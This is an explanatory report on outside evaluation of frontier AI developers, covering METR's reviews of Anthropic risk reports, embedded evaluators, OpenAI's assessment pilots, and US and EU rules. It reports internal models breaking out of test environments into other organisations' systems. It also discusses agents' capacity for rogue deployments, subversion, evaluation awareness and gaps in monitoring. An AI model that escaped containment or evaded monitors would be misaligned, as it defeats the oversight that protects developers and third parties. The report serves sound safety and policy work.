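| Balance | Is the trade-off between the company's interests and transparency reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the cuts bear on METR's disagreements or conclusions? | Only the details about differences between models | Not to any large extent |

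Materiality is the most useful criterion for readers, because they learn from it whether the missing text could change their view of the risk. In the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to summarise the removed evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The public version then included the fact that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing used for training, but not the figure.

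The criteria cover only passages that Anthropic redacted from a report. They don't apply to information that a developer leaves out from the start. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the information it disclosed only in private correspondence about Opus 4.6.

### The staff survey

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the survey more closely. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR saw the survey questions, an internal review, details of how Anthropic had followed up with respondents, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR also used what it had learned from the previous review.

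Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three employees first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

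A larger problem was that the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low, because the lowest available answer, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

METR also thought the survey's framing might encourage reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and one table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But because of its own earlier trials, METR doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

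The argument had two problems besides the survey. Ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could greatly speed up research by running every experiment while people still chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields without explaining why AI would automate it first.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

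METR also wrote an updated review to reflect corrections that it expected Anthropic to make, including one about the missing answer. The corrections removed one significant and one minor issue, but the survey's main weaknesses remained. For future surveys, METR suggested more participants, neutral wording and letting respondents answer with any percentage. It also suggested tracking direct signs of progress, such as how efficiently algorithms use computing power.

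### Dependence on good faith

When METR published the pilot review, it acknowledged that it had assumed good-faith answers for many claims, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to manipulate the process. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing increased between models.

METR tried to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. One interview could expose a crude lie that many staff knew about, but it would probably miss something known only to a small team.

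Even an honest developer strongly influences a review, because it writes the argument that the reviewers criticise. METR distinguishes this kind of review from a broader assessment in which outsiders make their own case about the risk. Reviewers can point out a missing danger, but they spend most of their time on the dangers the developer has listed.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews of the February risk report and the Opus 4.6 report. It let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Anthropic vetoed neither review. The only redaction concerned a minor point in the Opus 4.6 review, which METR reworded to reveal less about training. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact reviews but not veto them.

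### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report was somewhat less reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict and disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which was part of METR's main objection to the Opus 4.6 report. It updates the threshold for automated AI research and describes changes to the rules on redaction and review.

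Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. METR later reviewed two sections. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the misalignment section using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

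METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

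METR's heavily redacted companion assessment of AI research at Anthropic included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

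## Evaluators working inside the company

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depended on the documents and answers that Anthropic chose to provide. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can look for evidence that it hasn't offered.

### The case for embedding

One argument for placing evaluators inside the company is that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise there, often long before release, as Apollo Research points out. A misaligned model might start agents running there without permission, or try to corrupt its successor. Recent incidents during internal testing were less dramatic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during such testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, reports that Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which internal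 models reached the internet from misconfigured test environments and got into other organisations' systems. The paper also cites an August news report of a similar failure at Meta.

Risk also depends on how the company uses and monitors its models. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but it did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A test of the model alone could not have exposed this gap in the company's procedures. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring requirements.

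Tests of a model's final checkpoint come too late to catch harm during development, and they don't cover the company's own controls. Apollo Research also raises the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Records of the model's everyday work inside the company are less vulnerable to this problem because nobody staged the situations as tests.

These premises show that outsiders need internal information, but not that they need to work on site. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely, as some employees do. They favour working on site partly for security, because a developer can offer sensitive access on its own devices in a secure room rather than over the internet. Internal systems also change constantly, so a copy made for outsiders would soon be out of date, and the outsiders would struggle to confirm that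 it matched the original.

METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 support the case for embedding evaluators. One researcher examined only part of the company's agent monitoring and found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. These findings are better evidence for embedding than the Hugging Face incident, which showed the limits of late testing but doesn't prove that embedded evaluators would have prevented the break-in.

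The investigation at OpenAI that followed the incident had more mixed results. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site and stayed for six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of API credits. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts because the information OpenAI first provided had limitations. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and the transcripts were missing an estimated 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation.

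### What developers risk

Developers' most obvious worry is that an evaluator in the office may learn secrets by overhearing a conversation or seeing a system unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging evaluators' activity, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Similarly, US law bars certain senior bank examiners from accepting paid work from a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. With strict enough limits, an evaluator might pose less risk to a developer's secrets than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

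Legal exposure is harder to manage. If evaluators discover wrongdoing, a court may be able to demand their records. In one case, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedding is voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing to host evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because the evaluation is meant to find such problems. They also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad.

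Embedding evaluators takes staff time on both sides. Developers have to vet and equip them, much as they would new employees. The burden on evaluators is probably heavier, because few groups are qualified and their staff would have to leave other work, including testing models before release.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Before any chief executive promised to embed evaluators, METR was already planning to assess whole companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each developer periodically and combine the results into a public judgement on whether the industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems.

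Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR did most of the work without placing staff inside the companies, though it used some findings from the weeks its researcher spent at Anthropic. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

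METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running by themselves although nobody has allowed it or knows about it. It organised its evidence into six key facts, grouped as in a criminal investigation:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents could take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt such actions.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards.

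On means, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises evidence that, where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On opportunity, Charnock and colleagues cite METR's observation that developers varied in how thoroughly they tracked the use of computing power, which matters because a rogue agent needs computing power to run.

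METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The terms gave METR more editorial freedom than its earlier contracts had. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

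Each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell from the published list of four whether any others joined and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that the changes it didn't note had removed some interesting supporting details.

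METR was unusually frank in writing that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the pilot and how readily it objected to redactions. It also said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the main one was unflattering to the industry, but the absence of criticism of any one company is weak evidence about that company.

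### September's promises and Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any agreement to slow AI development, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not other developers followed. Gyges quotes the pledge in full.

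Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, and the AI Evaluator Forum says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for embedding evaluators. General support commits a company to much less than Amodei's pledge, which specified what the evaluators would do.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that the team would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make everything public, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see that material and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and the company was in early discussions with Hugging Face and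 others.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member METR team has company equipment and workspace. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). The Japanese report also says that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, though EconoTimes reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

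Removing the developer's veto over reports is a real change, because a review that Jurkovic and colleagues published five days after the announcement was still subject to Anthropic's veto under an older agreement. They expected future agreements to have different terms. Even without a veto, though, a developer can still remove the evidence from a report.

An evaluator could read every document in the company and still lack a sound way to measure the risk. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection in its title, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The objection doesn't count against embedding itself, since evaluators with less access would face the same problem with less information. But it does mean that embedding should be judged by whether evaluators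 produce findings other people can use, rather than by how many of them are in the office.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best case so far for judging evaluation from inside a company. It examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research and development. If AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, models could become dangerous faster than anyone can prepare.

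According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR about nine weeks into the eleven-week period. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment is therefore only a partial test of what employee-like access can achieve.

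METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 until then.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
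| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A pace 1.9 times the old one would mean the last year brought roughly two years' worth of earlier progress, while 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate depends on the choice of analysis at least as much as on statistical noise. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it has doubled its pace.

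METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, this means that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be only 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

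METR's estimate is about performance on well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. The result is therefore narrower than some headlines implied. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"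 would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but readers could not have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which limited what METR could share. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, because other experts might have weighed the evidence differently.

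A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding this information made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

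The assessment partly answers the objection that access is not evidence. METR used its access to produce a numerical estimate that no outsider could have made from public data, and it included the estimate's uncertainty and the results of other analyses. But the public can check the benchmark analysis much better than it can check METR's conclusions about risk, which depended on the material that Anthropic removed.

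### Three designs for embedded work

Charnock and colleagues list seven choices that a developer and an evaluator should settle before the evaluator is embedded: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, on what terms, what to publish, and whom to tell about serious problems. They give several options for each. For publication, these range from nothing to a detailed report.

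They recommend starting with three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and the controls that contain them, and whether models remain aligned throughout their development. The first includes whether monitoring covers the most consequential activity and whether warnings reach a reviewer in time. METR's account of its March pilot did not mention any assessment of how staff handled warnings, and Anthropic has said that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring.

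They prefer continuous assessment because monitoring arrangements change so often that findings can soon be out of date. A developer that isn't ready for continuous assessment could start with periodic visits, plus extra ones after serious incidents.

Apollo Research organises the work around what a developer needs to prove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. It concentrates on scheming and warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) specifies four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the ways in which its developer aligns and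 controls it or its successors:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

Cotra complained that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Apollo Research deals with this by writing the claims itself. Evaluators could disprove the third claim with a single clear example, but they could never fully verify it, because a search of the records might miss something. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because if a model can reason about subversion without leaving a detectable trace, finding no trace in the logs is weak evidence that it never tried.

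Evaluators need internal records to check claims about how a model was trained. Charnock and colleagues describe a technical error at Anthropic that caused rewards to depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. This could make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. An evaluator who tested only the finished model could not reliably discover the error.

A list of four claims keeps an assessment manageable but, like any fixed threat model, may omit the danger that matters. The broader list in the GovAI paper is more likely to reveal problems nobody thought to ask about, though it may be too much for a small team to cover well. Evaluators can combine the two approaches by testing the stated claims first and keeping some time for whatever else they notice on site.

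The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, dated 18 September, is about credibility more than method. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets out five conditions: independence, a range of evaluators and viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Only the letter asks developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. When evidence is as ambiguous as METR's, this would at least let readers see whether a second team drew the same conclusion.

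None of the designs would clearly have prevented Anthropic's redactions in November. The letter lets companies make redactions to protect critical intellectual property interests, and Charnock and colleagues allow a "narrowly defined right" to redact sensitive information. Details that could speed up a competitor's research arguably qualify under both. Charnock and colleagues would require evaluators to state whether redactions were material, as METR did, and to take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body where other safeguards have failed. None of these provisions would entitle a parliamentary committee to read the evidence.

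### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Their assignments differ a good deal.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will test its own design by having six of its staff work within OpenAI for four months. They will work on questions that match Apollo's four claims. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the rest.

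METR's first assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI says, in text quoted by Mowshowitz, that METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within agreed limits and use saved checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

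Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, and Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, but the work will give the public less of an independent check than the other assignments.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. It describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The table compares the pilot with the recommendations in the GovAI paper and the Forum's letter.

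| Question | Charnock and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | At least monitoring, agent controls and alignment | Models, significant incidents and the company's practices | Selected alignment tests |
| Access | Equal to staff doing similar work; the developer gives reasons for any refusal | Equal to senior staff doing similar work, with private conversations | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
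| Duration | Continuous | Not specified | Six weeks |
| Timing | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Not specified | December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Terms | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | No ownership by developers, no payment that depends on findings | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | A report without results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
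| Serious concerns | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | Direct contact with the board | OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can request more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so readers can judge how far the limits affected the result. The complete, unredacted findings will also go to the safety committee, which is outside OpenAI's management but still part of the organisation under assessment.

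The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because the argument for embedding evaluators is based on risks that arise before release. Transluce will be able to study at least one unreleased model but can share its findings only with OpenAI.

Researchers quickly compared the programme with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem really able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

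OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. But if such an employee contacts Apollo Research first, Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may make employees reluctant to raise safety concerns with them.

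Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it lets the company block a true statement by declining to confirm it. Apollo Research may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

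## Laws, codes and pledges on external evaluation

As long as embedding evaluators is voluntary, OpenAI and Anthropic can narrow the terms or stop hosting them. Laws could prevent that, but as of December 2026 they do little. California requires developers to publish their approach to outside testing but doesn't require them to arrange any, and the annual audits that Illinois requires don't begin until 2028. The EU asks for more, through a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with a binding law, while the White House relies on pledges.

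### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none need only say so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

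Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California law and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a framework that covers their use of third parties, as in California. The framework must also address risks from the internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

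The Illinois law adds an audit requirement that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, has no equivalent in California or New York. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit it annually. The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company that has to be audited, so the publicity from a bad audit may hurt a company more than the penalty.

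Under the law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include carrying out the developer's own framework, so much of the auditor's work will be checking whether the company kept its promises. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without asking whether the tests were any good.

### The EU's law and its code

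The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk", to evaluate the models and to assess and mitigate the risks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

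The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the details of external evaluation for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers don't have to sign the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that a company which follows the Code complies with the EU AI Act. Other developers have to prove compliance another way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty. A signatory that ignores the Code therefore loses its easiest defence if the European Commission investigates.

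Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories are exempt if they have shown that the model is as safe as another that already complies, or if they have made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

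Under the first exception, developers don't have to repeat an evaluation for every minor update. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison between models rests partly on benchmark scores. Similar scores are decent evidence that two models are about equally capable but weak evidence that they behave equally well, since a change in training can make a model more deceptive without affecting its biology score.

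Evaluators must also receive adequate access. The institute's examples include the model's activations and gradients, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. This is far more access than the usual black-box testing involves. But a developer can argue that less access is adequate for a particular test. The three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues are one attempt to settle such arguments.

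Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests, whether the developer or an outsider runs them. Tests must be reproducible and have both internal validity, meaning the result doesn't come from a flaw in the set-up, and external validity, meaning it holds outside the test. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a duty to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Testers must match their elicitation effort to what realistic attackers could do and how people will use the model, for example by adjusting the tools, fine-tuning or computing power.

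A developer can't meet these standards just by hiring an outsider to run a weak test. The Code does allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Such a method might do so for a model far below a danger threshold, but rarely for one near it.

### What the Commission has yet to settle

The Commission can also evaluate models itself. The AI Act gives it access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means", and in March 2026 the Commission drafted a regulation to define this access more precisely. According to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the draft covers model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission could make a developer switch off any logging that would track the tests, so the developer couldn't adapt the model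 to them. It could also keep a model off the market as an interim measure.

These powers would belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a private evaluator that a developer hires under the Code would still have to negotiate access.

Risto Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, supports the access powers but considers the rules on experts' independence too weak. They cover only the previous 12 months, and the Commission only has to take conflicts of interest into account. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. Because so few people are qualified, Uuk would let experts move straight from developers into evaluation until August 2028, but would bar them from working for a developer for 12 months after their appointment. The draft has no minimum length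 for an evaluation and no requirement to publish the results.

The European Commission's AI Office has proposed a system for scoring the qualifications and independence of evaluators hired by developers. Experts from 19 organisations discussed it in July 2026. The Commission wants evaluators to have expertise in the relevant field, skill in testing, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A strict system would exclude weak or dependent evaluators, but it could also make the Code's second exception easier to use. If only a few groups qualify and all of them are busy, a developer can truthfully report that it found no qualified evaluator available.

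The AI Office has also begun work on embedded evaluation, which barely existed when the Code was written. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announces a workshop for January 2027. Its definition of embedded evaluation requires access "over an extended period", so METR's and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI would probably not count. The workshop's questions include when a developer may redact or delay a report and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

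The workshop won't create new duties, but it could affect how existing ones are interpreted. The Code often expects signatories to match at least the state of the art. If the AI Office comes to regard embedding as the state of the art for some risks, it could argue that signatories already have to allow it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of protection:

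1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outsider has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is closer to an audit than to an evaluation, because an outsider could find that every monitor works without measuring how much the model would help someone make a virus.

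The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

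*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, October 2026). The short deadline favours auditors that a company already works with, because a new one would first have to negotiate access and confidentiality.

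### Government testing under the executive order

Executive Order 14409, from 2 June 2026, covers government testing of AI models, mainly for hacking ability. It directs national security agencies to create a classified benchmark and identify "covered frontier models" that reach its threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. The order is binding on the agencies but voluntary for developers.

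The White House finished its AI model evaluation framework by the August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but the reason for keeping the whole procedure secret is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards while government agencies keep the final decision. Several of these centres already have secure facilities and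 don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take some time.

CAISI's separate voluntary testing agreements now extend to Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two oldest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were renegotiated to match the current administration's priorities.

### Three proposals in Congress

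Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of them law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit requirement would still apply.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version introduced in July included independent audits and uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

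Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. An evaluation could then stop a release, which no external evaluator can do under the state laws or the accord. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a developer could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by inviting a different evaluator. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

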